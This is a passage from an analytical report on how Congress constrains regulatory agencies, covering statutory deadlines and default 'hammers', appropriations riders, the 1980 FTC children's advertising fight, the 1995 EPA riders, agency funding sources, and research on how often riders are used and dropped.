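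The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the EPA 90 days to publish a first list of hazardous air pollutants. After listing a pollutant, the agency had 180 days to propose an emission standard and another 180 to issue it. The standard had to protect public health, and the agency had very little room to consider cost. Listing a pollutant therefore committed the EPA to issuing a rule within a year that could be very expensive. The easiest way to avoid the rule was to leave the pollutant off the list, and the EPA largely did that. Lazarus reports that by 1990 the EPA had acted on only seven of the 274 known hazardous substances in the air.

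Congress had already tried adding a deadline in 1977, when it gave the EPA one year to decide on four pollutants but left the demanding health standard in place. John Graham, who studied the programme in 1985, called its deadlines "ludicrous". According to Shapiro and Glicksman, Graham also found that the effort to meet them achieved little and took staff away from writing standards for new factories.

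In 1990 Congress changed almost everything about the programme at once. It listed 189 pollutants by name, so the EPA no longer had to decide whether each was hazardous. It told the agency to start with what technology could achieve, taking cost into account, and to consider the remaining health risk later. It also set a schedule, ending in November 2000, for regulating every type of industrial plant that emitted large amounts of the listed pollutants. If the EPA was more than eighteen months late with one type, each plant of that type had to apply for its own emission limit, which the state or other permitting authority would set at the level it thought the EPA would have required.

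GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) checked what the EPA had done by April 2005 under three parts of the 1990 amendments.

| Part of the 1990 amendments | Deadlines | Met on time | Met late | Not yet met | Average delay when late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | 83 | 16 | 45 | 22 | 24 months |
| Toxic air pollutants | 229 | 13 | 195 | 21 | 25 months |
| Acid rain | 26 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 15 months |

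The toxics programme was the least punctual of the three, meeting under 6 percent of its deadlines. But in fifteen years the EPA also wrote technology standards covering 174 categories of sources, after acting on seven substances in the previous twenty years. The two figures count different things, since one standard can cover many pollutants, but the change is too large to be explained by that difference.

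The default's contribution is harder to isolate because it arrived together with the new list, the technology standard and the schedule. It was also weaker than the default for hazardous waste, which was a ban. The EPA could miss a deadline by up to eighteen months without consequence, and after that companies faced paperwork and uncertainty. The grace period for the last categories ran out in May 2002, and companies in the categories the EPA had not finished had to begin applying for individual limits.

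The 21 unmet deadlines suggest that the technology standard mattered a great deal. Nineteen were for the later reviews, in which the EPA had to judge whether the risk left over after a technology standard was acceptable. It completed its first such review only in March 2005. Similar judgements about health had held up the programme before 1990. The EPA could find out fairly well what the better-run plants in an industry had achieved, but deciding how much cancer risk to accept was much harder, even with a deadline.

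The acid rain part of the law had the best record, and its task was more precisely defined. The statute set the reductions in sulfur dioxide for a specified number of plants in a single industry. Power companies could trade allowances, so the EPA had fewer decisions to make about how each plant should comply. EPA officials told GAO that this part of the law had also led to fewer lawsuits than other parts.

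According to GAO, the EPA had finished 111 of the 114 tasks that had no deadline, or 97 percent, but only 293 of the 338 with one, or 87 percent. This doesn't mean that deadlines slowed the agency, because many of the tasks with deadlines were large industry-wide rules or repeated reviews of old standards. GAO also gives no completion times for the tasks without deadlines, so its figures don't show whether the EPA finished them sooner or later than the tasks with deadlines.

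### Did distrust cause the failures?

Lazarus thinks Congress helped cause the failures it complained about. He illustrates this with an invented statute that orders the new EPA to build, within six months, a control room from which operators can steer the weather and track every chemical in use. The EPA can't do it, but a court makes it try. OMB objects to the waste, and the appropriations committees provide very little money. When the deadline passes, the subcommittees that wrote the law hold angry hearings and write a stricter one. EPA staff spend their time on lawsuits and testimony. When the EPA finally produces a plan, industry persuades a court to block it because the evidence for it is so thin.

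In 1972 Congress gave the EPA four years to review about 50,000 pesticides that it had approved, or inherited, under looser rules. The agency thought the job would take at least ten. By 1984 it had dealt with fewer than half of the 600 active ingredients and none of the 900 other ingredients. Companies or campaigners challenged at least 80 percent of its major rules in court, and its officials testified to Congress more than 200 times in a single two-year term. Each failure made Congress trust the agency less and write tighter laws, which the agency then also failed to carry out.

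Lazarus traces the pattern to a public that wanted a clean environment but had not accepted what it would cost. In his account a hostile administrator was not the main cause, because the pattern existed under President Carter, when Democrats held both Congress and the White House, and continued after William Ruckelshaus replaced Burford in 1983. Legislators could vote for the goal in one committee and withhold the money in another. Jamie Whitten, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled the EPA's budget, suggested in 1972 that a legislator might write a law three times as strong as he wanted in the hope that enough of it would be carried out. If Whitten was right, legislators never expected the agency to meet some of its deadlines, and the share of deadlines it missed overstates how far it strayed from their wishes.

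Defenders of deadlines reply that even missed deadlines have effects. The two institutes' 1985 study, *Necessary But Need Improvement*, concluded that deadlines attracted managers' attention, helped programmes get money and sometimes prompted new approaches. Twenty years later, GAO similarly believed that the deadlines had given the EPA a structure for getting through hundreds of tasks, even though rules were late. Total emissions of the six most common air pollutants fell by 54 percent between 1970 and 2004, while the economy and the population grew. That fall had many causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the statutes simply failed.

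A deadline also gives a court something definite to enforce. The 1990 amendments required the EPA to limit fumes from groups of consumer and commercial products, with dates from 1999 to 2003 for the later groups. The agency took no action on fifteen of these rules. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sued, and by 2005 the two sides had agreed on what the EPA must do and were waiting for the court to set the dates. Without the statutory dates, the Sierra Club would have had to argue that the delay was unreasonable. Shapiro and Glicksman found that courts in such cases sometimes accepted that the science was too complex to rush, and were somewhat sympathetic when agencies said an order would take resources from more important projects. Judges were strictest when an agency missed a timetable it had proposed itself.

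The same fifteen rules also support Lazarus's argument. The EPA told GAO that it had set them aside to work on toxic air pollutants, and that many states had issued similar rules. Congress had set deadlines for both tasks, so the deadlines did not show which one it considered more important. That limits the use here of an argument Shapiro and Glicksman mention, that such a shift is no misuse of resources because deadlines reflect Congress's priorities. Only the toxics standards had a default that would apply if the EPA missed its deadline. The EPA did not give this as its reason, but its choice is what one would expect from an agency trying to avoid the worse consequence.

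Lazarus's argument is strongest against large numbers of plain deadlines. By 1989, according to the EPA's head at the time, Congress and the courts had imposed 800 deadlines. A hammer breaks the cycle at one point, because the public gets some protection even when the agency fails, and Congress has less reason to respond with another law. A hammer doesn't reduce the agency's workload, though, and may make the workload problem worse for every programme that lacks one. Lazarus expected the EPA to fail at the tasks in the 1984 waste amendments as it had failed before. He was wrong about land disposal, where the hammers applied, but right about the 1987 Clean Water Act amendments, which relied mainly on plain dates. The EPA missed all of its early deadlines under the 1987 amendments.

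The cycle can also end in looser laws. In 1996, after years of missed drinking water deadlines, Congress reduced its requirements. By then Republicans had won control of Congress, and the loudest complaints came from the states and towns that had to pay for the tests.

### Hammers in other fields

Congress has occasionally used hammers outside environmental law. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to write new rules for food labels by November 1992. If it missed the date, the rules it had already proposed would become final. In a 1995 study, the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill concluded that this provision had strengthened the FDA at every stage of the rulemaking. Anyone who wanted a different rule, including officials elsewhere in the administration, had to persuade the agency before the deadline. But Magill also found that the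 hammer drew staff away from other work and left no room to change the timetable.

This hammer differs from the one in the waste amendments because the agency wrote the default itself. It protects against delay and against interference by the budget office, but it would do little to restrain an agency that had drifted from its mandate, because the agency could propose the rule it wanted and wait for it to take effect.

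Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that hammers now matter at least as much for their effect on lawsuits as for making agencies act on time, the purpose that most writing on them discusses. He supports this by comparing two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis.

One part of the Dodd-Frank Act required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the act created, could adjust the requirements by rule, but if it issued no rule within eighteen months of opening, strict standards in the statute would take effect. Lenders responded by giving the bureau large amounts of data. For example, they warned that the proposed limits on fees would make small loans harder to get, and asked the bureau to exempt fees on those loans. The bureau refused a full exemption but revised the limits.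 Nobody sued, and when a later constitutional case threatened the bureau, mortgage industry groups told the Supreme Court that undoing the rules would be catastrophic.

Another part required the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases "reasonable and proportional" to cost, but set no cap to apply until the Federal Reserve wrote a rule. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents, then in 2011 set it at 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, or 23 cents on a $40 sale. Lipton suspects that it raised the figure because it feared the banks would sue. Merchants sued for a lower cap and lost in 2014. Other merchants sued in North Dakota, where a district court struck down the rule in 2025. The case is on appeal, and if the ruling stands, no cap will apply until the Federal Reserve writes a new one.

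Lipton's explanation is that lenders would have faced the harsher statute if they had defeated the mortgage rule, while banks would have faced no limit if they had defeated the debit card rule. It helps the comparison that both provisions were in the same law and dealt with powerful financial companies. Lipton also shows how the lenders behaved while regulators were writing the rules, which supports his account better than the difference in outcomes alone would.

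But the debit card lawsuits came from merchants, who wanted a stricter rule, and a hammer might have encouraged such suits. If the default had been a statutory cap of 10 cents, as Lipton imagines, merchants who defeated the 21-cent rule would have won a cap less than half as high. A strict default discourages the regulated industry from challenging a rule but encourages challenges from those who want more regulation. Under the mortgage rules, borrowers were in the same position as merchants, yet they did not sue. They were scattered, whereas merchants had trade associations and a stake in every sale.

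The two programmes also differed in other ways. A new consumer agency wrote the mortgage rules, for an industry whose loans had just helped to cause a financial crisis. The Federal Reserve was an old agency settling a dispute over money between two groups of businesses. Any of these differences might explain why one rule lasted and the other did not. Because the two cases were chosen after their outcomes were known, they can illustrate how a hammer might discourage lawsuits, but not how often it does or how much of the difference between these two rules it caused.

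Lipton's own discussion of credit card late fees shows one way a default can lose its force. A 2009 law required these fees to be reasonable and proportional, with criteria that applied directly to card companies. It also let the regulator name an amount it would presume lawful. In 2010 the Federal Reserve chose $25 for a first late payment and $35 for later ones, and card companies began basing their fees on those amounts. In 2024 the consumer bureau tried to replace them with $8, but a Texas court blocked the change. The companies lost nothing by suing, because blocking the new rule left them under the generous old one instead of the stricter statutory standard. Lipton thinks the bureau should have withdrawn the old amounts first, so that the companies would have faced that standard while the bureau wrote a new rule.

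## How does a limit on funds restrain a regulator?

A limitation rider leaves an agency's legal powers in place but denies it money for one use of them. In the spending act for 2008, Congress barred the EPA from using "the funds made available under this Act" to issue one proposed rule on toxic air pollutants. The EPA kept all its authority over those pollutants, but it could not pay a lawyer to finish the rule or an official to sign it.

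### What stops officials from spending the money anyway

The Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation. The Antideficiency Act, which dates from the nineteenth century, applies this rule to individual officials. They may not spend more than Congress has provided, promise money before Congress provides it, or, except in emergencies, accept unpaid work. When a rider forbids spending on an activity, no money is available for it, so even an hour of paid staff time on it breaks the limit.

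An agency that breaks the act must report the violation to the president and Congress. The official responsible can lose their job, and a deliberate violation carries up to two years in prison, although prosecutors seem never to have brought such a case. GAO also polices these limits. In 2015 it concluded that the EPA had violated the act with a social media campaign for a water rule, because riders banned spending on covert propaganda and on urging the public to lobby Congress.

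Some presidents have argued that riders of this kind intrude on their power to carry out the law. Nelson agrees in *Unfaithful Execution of the Law* (2017), and adds that riders bypass the public comment that agencies must seek before they change a rule. According to Copeland's *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* (2008), the Supreme Court had not yet ruled on whether riders intrude on presidential power, but it had accepted that Congress can change the law in a spending act if it does so clearly. Copeland, who worked for the Congressional Research Service, knew of no president who had told an agency to ignore a rider on its rules.

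### Four types of rider

Copeland searched the 2008 act and found nearly two dozen provisions that restricted regulation, which he sorted into four types.

| What the rider blocks | A clause from the 2008 act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of a particular proposed rule | The EPA could not issue or carry out its January 2007 proposal on toxic air pollutants, which would have let some factories leave the strictest standards. | A stricter policy from 1995 stayed in force. |
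| Any rule on a subject | The Transportation Department could not add to the three existing tire grades, for treadwear, traction and temperature resistance. | Tires carried no grade for fuel economy. |
| Carrying out or enforcing a rule | The Agriculture Department could not pay anyone to inspect horses for slaughter. | Companies could not sell horse meat for people to eat, because the law requires inspection. |
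| Action before a condition is met | The Indian Health Service could not apply a 1987 rule on eligibility until it had requested the extra money and Congress had enacted it. | The earlier eligibility rules stayed in force. |

A ban on funding officials stops a business that needs their approval before it can act. This is why the horse clause stopped an industry, while the tire clause spared one a new duty. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes another such ban in the House's spending bill for 2027. The bill forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money on receiving applications for trials that involve heritable genetic changes to human embryos, and no such trial can begin without an application. A rider on an AI regulator would likewise hold developers back if they needed a licence to release a model, but would give them more freedom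 if they did not.

A rider cannot repeal a rule that is already in force. Copeland points out that companies must still obey it, for example by running their pollution controls, even if no federal inspector can check.

### Why riders are negative and temporary

In the mid-1800s, the House and Senate adopted rules that discourage members from making policy in spending bills, because quarrels over policy were delaying funding. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno, 2023) explains that a limitation clause is acceptable because Congress has no obligation to fund everything it has authorized. But the clause may only withhold money, not give officials new duties or change their discretion under existing law.

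An amendment's wording can decide whether the chair allows it. One amendment to the fortifications bill for 1910 required that all material bought under the bill be American, and the chair ruled it out of order. The sponsor rephrased it to forbid spending on anything except American goods, and the chair allowed it.

These rules have large gaps. They apply only if a member objects, and the House usually votes in advance to waive most objections. Senators can admit a policy amendment by voting that it is relevant to policy language already in the House bill. Once the president signs the bill, any policy clause in it has the full force of law.

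A rider normally lasts only as long as the act that contains it. Even when a spending act clearly changes other law, courts presume that the change applies only for that fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts*. Congress can overcome the presumption with words such as "each year thereafter", but more often it repeats the clause in later acts. Copeland found five restrictions that appeared in every year's legislation from 1999 to 2008. One of them, which exempts small farms from workplace safety rules, dated back to at least 1991. Congress also kept banning a rule on the cost of animal and plant disease emergencies after the Agriculture Department withdrew the proposal in 2005.

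Annual renewal makes a rider easier to correct than a permanent statute, but it also lets whoever controls Congress that year decide whether to restrain the regulator. In 1975 Congress told the Transportation Department to set fuel economy standards for cars, and from 1996 to 2001 Congress used a rider to freeze them. The rider was a case of coalitional drift, in which a later Congress departs from the goals of an earlier one, because the department had kept to its mandate.

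Congress can pass such riders because it has to pass the spending bills that carry them. Several of the riders Copeland studied also existed as separate bills that never advanced. Real estate agents, for example, wanted to keep banks out of their business. Members introduced bills to do this in one Congress after another, but only the version in the spending acts became law.

### Ceilings, floors, reports and budget cuts

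Riders are easy to confuse with other instructions about money. A ceiling permits an activity but caps its cost, usually with the words "not to exceed". A floor requires an agency to spend at least a stated sum on something. An overall budget cut reduces what the agency can do but lets its head choose what to give up, so the agency can protect a rule that Congress dislikes.

Report language is the instructions in the committee reports that accompany spending bills. It is not law, because the president never signs it, but *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023) notes that agencies are generally expected to comply. The committee that wrote an instruction will decide on the agency's money again next year and can turn an ignored instruction into a binding clause.

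The FDA bill for 2027 shows how easily bill text and report language can be confused. Newberger and colleagues count 143 "riders" on the FDA, but these are in the committee report. One would stop the agency from considering certain trial data from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company could not rely on that instruction in court, but it could rely on the embryo clause, which is in the bill itself.

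### The Federal Trade Commission and children's advertising

Congress went much further against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1980. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and at the time no statute defined "unfair". In 1978, after petitions from three advocacy groups, the FTC proposed to restrict television advertising to children. The proposal, described in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004), would have banned all advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand the purpose of advertising. For older children, it would have banned advertisements for the foods worst for their teeth and made the sellers of other sugary foods pay for health messages.

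*Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Westen, 2006) reports that advertisers, broadcasters and food companies raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's budget, to fight the plan. Westen, who had run the proceeding, thought that combining so many proposals was a mistake because it united every industry they threatened. A *Washington Post* editorial said the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny".

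Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, had expected few members of Congress to side with sellers of junk food against children, an error he admits in *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981). By 1979 funeral directors, used-car dealers, insurers and others were also asking Congress to stop FTC rules or investigations. That autumn the appropriations committees threatened to withhold all the agency's money until Congress passed a new authorizing statute. The last one had expired in 1977, and members had argued ever since about how far to curb the agency.

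Before 1980, agencies usually stayed open when their funding lapsed. In late April of that year, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti issued an opinion on the Antideficiency Act. He called the act's language "plain and unambiguous" and concluded that an agency without an appropriation could not keep its staff at work, according to the Bangor Daily News's *Meet the man who paved the way for government shutdowns* (2019). A week later the FTC's money ran out, and newspapers described its lawyers packing case files into boxes. It was the first agency to close under the opinion, and it stayed closed for one day, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025).

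Congress restored the money and passed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*. President Carter had promised to veto any bill that would cripple the agency, but he signed this one on 28 May. In his *Statement on Signing H.R. 2313* (1980), Carter welcomed the FTC's first authorization in three years but called other parts of the law, including a legislative veto over the agency's rules, "less satisfactory".

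The act permanently barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for a rule in the children's advertising case or a very similar one. It also barred the agency, through fiscal 1982, from spending money to start any new rulemaking that would restrict commercial advertising as unfair. Because the act was an authorizing statute, the spending ban was not strictly a limitation rider, but it worked like one. It covered all commercial advertising and expired after about two years, while the permanent ban covered little more than a single case.

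Neither clause ended the children's case outright, because the FTC could still call the advertising deceptive. But the act required it to publish the text of a rule before going further, and its staff could not write one that worked. Westen recalls that only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, had an audience that was half young children. A threshold low enough to cover Saturday morning cartoons would have banned advertising on programmes whose viewers were more than 80 percent older children and adults. The staff also had trouble defining harmful foods, because dried fruit and potato chips turned out to be among the worst for teeth.

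The FTC closed the case in 1981, after President Reagan appointed a new chairman who opposed it. Westen believes the reasons were mainly political, while Beales puts more weight on the practical problems and on a proposal that went too far. The legal scholar Luke Herrine told The Capitol Forum that Beales's widely cited history of the episode is a myth. The new law, the new chairman and the drafting problems all came within a year or so, so nobody can say how much effect the limits on authority and money had on their own.

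The change to the definition of "unfair" lasted longer. In December 1980 the FTC sent Congress a narrower definition, and in 1994 Congress put a version of it into the statute. A practice is now unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence but may not make it the main basis for its decision.

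This test would have made the advertising case much harder to bring, because parents can refuse to buy the cereal. The FTC could still act when parents had no such choice. In the early 1990s it brought cases against companies whose television ads urged children to call Santa Claus or Popeye on numbers that charged their parents by the minute. Control over funding had given Congress leverage in 1980, but Congress needed an authorizing statute to settle what the agency's mandate meant.

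Pertschuk's account also shows how annual funding can restrain an agency without any clause. In 1979 Joseph Early, a member of the House appropriations subcommittee, asked what the FTC had ever done for the people of Worcester, Massachusetts, and walked out when Pertschuk could not answer. His staff then searched the Worcester newspaper and found fifteen advertisements that reflected the agency's work, such as one for discounted Levi's jeans. Pertschuk wrote to Early about them, and a year later Early praised the agency. The FTC also backed down on some matters because Congress was threatening to act.

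### The EPA riders of 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and soon tried to restrain the EPA through its budget. The House spending bill for 1996 cut the agency's funding by about a third and included seventeen riders on subjects such as wetlands, sewage overflows, toxic emissions from oil refineries, and radon and arsenic in drinking water. Supporters at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called such riders an "imperfect solution" but thought some rules were bad enough to need immediate relief.

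On 28 July 1995 the House voted 212 to 206 to remove the riders, with moderate Republicans joining most Democrats. Three days later it voted again and tied, 210 to 210, which put the riders back. In November it voted 227 to 194 to tell its negotiators to drop them. The negotiators removed most, but President Clinton vetoed the bill in December over its remaining riders and its cuts. The final spending law of April 1996 restored much of the EPA's money and left out most of the seventeen riders.

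The veto came during a wider budget fight in which parts of the government closed twice. The closures put little pressure on Clinton, because the public mostly blamed Congress. Carter faced a different choice in 1980, because the dispute had closed only the FTC and the bill restored the agency's firm legal basis.

Yet Clinton signed the fuel economy freeze that same autumn. It was a single clause in a transportation bill and attracted far less attention than the seventeen riders on clean air and water. This suggests that riders are most likely to become law when few people notice them. Congress also achieved one aim of the EPA package through ordinary legislation. The Delaney Clause banned additives in processed food, including pesticide residues, if they caused cancer in people or laboratory animals. In 1996 Congress replaced this ban, for pesticides, with a standard of "reasonable certainty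 of no harm".

### Stopping a rule and getting a better one

Congress can use a funding rider to stop a rule, but not to make an agency write a good one. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10 and no rule exists yet, so policy is at 0. Congress wants 4 and the agency wants 9. If the agency proposes 9, Congress prefers no rule, because 0 is four points from its ideal and 9 is five. Congress then passes a rider to block the rule, and policy stays at 0.

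An agency that expects a rider will propose something just under 8, which Congress slightly prefers to no rule. The threat of a rider then moves policy by only about one point and leaves it almost four points from where Congress wanted it. A rider is useless against an agency that proposes 1, because blocking the rule would only make policy weaker. Congress had this problem with the EPA in the 1980s.

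A rider can backfire if the statute contains a hammer, a provision that takes effect automatically when the agency misses a deadline. If Congress had used a rider to stop the EPA from finishing its 1986 rule on solvents, the automatic ban on disposing of them on land would have taken effect.

Conditional riders can influence what a rule contains. In 1999 and 2000 Congress allowed the Interior Department to issue new rules on mining only if they were "not inconsistent" with a report by the National Research Council. In November 2000 the department issued its rule, declared that the rule met the condition, and set it to take effect on the last day of the Clinton administration. The department judged its own compliance, and mining companies had to go to court to challenge the rule.

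Congress has also used funding limits to stop the EPA from delaying a rule. In January 2001 the EPA cut the arsenic limit in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, and the new Bush administration postponed the rule. That November Congress forbade the agency to spend money on delaying it further. The ban may have changed little, because the EPA had announced a few weeks earlier that it would keep the new limit. However, the White House budget office still listed the rule as a priority for revision. The ban could force action only because the EPA had already written the rule.

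To get a new rule, Congress has to order the agency to write one. The 2008 act required the EPA to spend at least $3.5 million on a rule making companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, with a draft due within nine months and a final rule within eighteen. The EPA missed both deadlines but issued the final rule in September 2009, about three months late and under a new president. Congress had let the agency choose the "appropriate thresholds" for reporting, but it soon used a rider to stop the EPA from applying the rule to livestock manure.

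The same act ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be made into bombs. It specified much of what the rule had to contain, including a register of owners and an appeals process, and gave the department a year to finish. The department proposed a rule in August 2011, more than three years late, and still had not issued a final rule ten years later.

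So spending acts can require action as well as forbid it, but these requirements have the same weakness as the plain deadlines in environmental law. An agency can spend the $3.5 million and still produce a weak or late rule. It can also fail to spend the money, which raises the separate problem of impoundment. A ban is easier to obey and to check because the agency complies by doing nothing.

### Where the agency's money comes from

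A rider usually covers only money that Congress appropriates, so an agency with another source of money may escape it. For example, Congress first stopped paying horse slaughter inspectors in the spending act for 2006. The slaughterhouses offered to pay for inspections themselves, and the Agriculture Department wrote a rule that let them. The 2008 rider had to bar the department from carrying out that rule too.

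A regulator can also get around a funding limit through the states, which enforce many federal environmental and workplace rules, often with their own money. It can issue guidance instead of a formal rule, or the president can move the work elsewhere. In 1986 a House committee voted to stop funding the unit of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that reviewed other agencies' rules. James Miller, the head of OMB, replied that the reviews would continue in the White House, the Justice Department or the Commerce Department. Congress kept the unit open in return for more transparency.

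Regulators get their money in several ways, which give Congress different amounts of control:

- The EPA depends mostly on annual appropriations, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office.
- The FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission collect fees from industry but need an appropriations act to spend them, so riders still reach them. In November 2023 a member of the House said of one spending bill that "we turn off rulemaking" at the securities regulator when it lacks proper cost-benefit analysis, the *Congressional Record* (2023) shows.
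- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges those banks and spends the money without an annual appropriation.
- The Federal Reserve pays for itself out of its own earnings.

The wording of the real estate clause fits this pattern. It said that neither the Federal Reserve nor the Treasury "may determine" that real estate brokerage was a financial activity, and it applied for two fiscal years. It did not mention funds. A ban on spending appropriated money would have stopped the Treasury but not the Federal Reserve.

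When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it kept the Bureau out of the annual appropriations process. Each year the director could draw whatever was reasonably necessary from the Federal Reserve, up to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The statute also barred the appropriations committees from reviewing this money. A lender that disliked a Bureau rule could not ask those committees for an ordinary rider against it, because their bill did not contain the Bureau's funds.

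Payday lenders challenged the arrangement, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that it violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in May 2024, in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The 2010 act met that test, and the Constitution did not require Congress to vote on the money every year. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the ruling would let Congress create agencies that did not have to answer to it for their spending.

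Congress still had some control, since it could change the 2010 act. In July 2025 it cut the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, which lowered the maximum the Bureau could draw that year from about $823 million to about $446 million. It used a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A Senate committee had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate parliamentarian found that this broke the rules for such bills.

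The lower cap did not forbid any particular rule. It hardly constrained Russell Vought, then the acting director, who wanted a much smaller Bureau and had already asked the Federal Reserve for no money for one quarter. The cap will matter more to a later director who wants to do more, because only a new law can raise it.

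## Do riders and budget cuts change what agencies do?

A rider usually stops the rule it names, at least for a year. The broader effects of riders and budget cuts on an agency's behaviour are harder to measure, because officials who expect a rider may drop a rule before Congress votes, and a budget cut often arrives together with a new agency head. Several studies find that Congress gains real influence from controlling funds, but that a shortage of money is seldom the main reason an agency changes what it does.

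### How often Congress uses riders

The fullest counts of riders come from the political scientist Jason MacDonald. His *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010) uses one data set of riders in the bills that the House Appropriations Committee reported from 1993 to 2002, and another of all riders that forbade regulatory action from 1989 to 2009. Congress used more riders when its majority had reason to distrust how the president would direct the agencies.

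MacDonald (2013), in *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, tracked riders through each year's spending acts. He found them by searching for "no" and "none", which nearly always begin such clauses, and reading what followed. He identified 105 different riders that blocked rules. The median rider lasted two years, but the mean was almost five because a few lasted for decades. For example, the clause on eligibility for the Indian Health Service appeared every year from 1988 to 2009. Congress made far less use of its power to cancel rules under the Congressional Review Act. Copeland reports that agencies submitted nearly 48,000 final rules between April 1996 and April 2008, and that Congress overturned one.

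MacDonald also used a Cox regression to estimate how much various circumstances raise or lower the chance that Congress will drop a rider in a given year, if the rider has lasted until then.

| Circumstance | Yearly chance that Congress drops the rider | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different parties held Congress and the presidency when the rider began, and one party now holds both | 40 to 72 percent higher | Statistically significant in all four versions of the model |
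| The same division between the parties continues | 26 to 28 percent lower | Weak, and only after adjusting for other factors |
| The rider restrains an independent commission | Around 80 percent lower | Significant, but imprecise |
| The rider blocks a rule that a statute requires | Somewhat higher | Not significant |

These percentages are relative. The data cover 105 riders over a combined 512 years, so Congress dropped at most about one in five riders a year. An increase of 54 percent, one of MacDonald's middle estimates, would raise a 20 percent yearly chance of being dropped to about 31 percent.

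This pattern makes sense if Congress uses riders when it doesn't trust the president to restrain an agency. Members whose party also holds the White House can ask the president to stop a rule. That works less well with an independent commission, because even a president from their own party has less control over it.

But these figures describe what Congress did, and a rider can end because it succeeded in keeping policy unchanged until Congress could legislate. In 1999 the EPA proposed to charge pesticide makers more for processing their safety tests. Congress blocked the increase in five successive spending acts, the last few under a Republican president who might have stopped the increase anyway. In 2004 Congress passed a law that made the EPA adopt a fee schedule Congress had chosen, and dropped the rider.

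### Riders that work without becoming law

In 2001 the House changed a Transportation Department policy with a rider that never became law. The department planned to let Mexican trucking companies apply to carry goods throughout the United States, after Mexico won an arbitration case over access to American roads. The House, which President Bush's party controlled, voted to forbid any spending on processing the applications, and Bush threatened a veto. Negotiators then dropped the ban, provided $140 million for border inspection stations and wrote safety conditions for the trucks into the bill. According to MacDonald, Bush had intended to admit the trucks without such inspections.

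MacDonald sees what followed as an even larger victory, because the department did not open the stations and few Mexican trucks had gone beyond the border area by 2007. That outcome pleased opponents of the trucks, but it is a poor example of congressional control because the department failed to do what Congress had paid for.

Researchers cannot measure the power of riders by counting them. An agency might, for example, consider ten rules that Congress dislikes. It abandons six because it expects riders, Congress blocks one, and the agency finishes the other three. A researcher would count one rider, although the power to pass riders had stopped seven rules. If officials could predict perfectly which rules Congress would block, they would abandon them all, and the researcher would count no riders. A count of zero could therefore mean that the power is very strong or that it has no effect,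 which statisticians call an identification problem.

The count can also be too high because Congress sometimes renews a ban after the agency has abandoned the rule, as it did with the Agriculture Department's rule on disease emergencies.

*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), an article about the FTC in *Regulation*, took the argument about foresight much further. It suggested that appropriations subcommittees reward agencies that serve members' constituents, so officials would do what Congress wants without a hearing or order. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because the theory fits whether or not Congress intervenes.

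A good test of whether the threat of a rider influences agencies would compare what they propose when the threat changes and little else does. Researchers could compare proposals from agencies that do and do not depend on annual appropriations, before and after an election that divides the government. MacDonald's 2013 study tracks riders rather than proposals, so its evidence that a threat alone can influence an agency comes mainly from the trucks case.

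### Riders as bargaining positions

Most proposed riders probably do not frighten anyone. A fact sheet from Democratic Congressman Bobby Scott's office, *Democrats Eliminate Every Single Extreme Republican Policy Rider from Appropriations Package*, lists more than 140 provisions that Republicans sought in three fiscal 2026 spending bills, which covered commerce, justice and science; energy and water; and the interior and environment. According to the fact sheet, negotiators removed all of them.

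This source is partisan, and its count covers provisions that Democrats opposed, so it does not show how many riders remained in the final acts. Some of the provisions were not limitation riders. One would have required the Interior Department to sell onshore oil and gas leases every quarter, and another would have made it reissue a rule removing federal protection from gray wolves. Many others targeted Biden administration rules on subjects such as guns and vehicle emissions. Republicans held the presidency by then and could try to undo those rules through the agencies, so they gave up less than a reader might infer from the count.

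Many of the provisions were also old. *Contentious Policy Riders in FY24 Appropriations Bills* (2023), a list by other opponents (the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross and the Clean Budget Coalition), already included bans on funding for gun buybacks and for a climate research center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. Both bans reappeared two years later.

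Such riders are easy to propose. They let members show voters where they stand and give negotiators something to trade. The minority party can usually insist on a trade because most spending bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

Democrats have done the same. In 2007 a Democratic House voted to stop funding for President Bush's order giving political appointees more control over agencies' rules. The final spending act left the ban out, and members reportedly put a similar one in the next year's bill. An agency that has seen dozens of these proposals fail has little reason to change a rule in response to another. The trucks rider was more credible because the full House had voted for it and it concerned a decision the department was about to make.

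### EPA enforcement under Reagan

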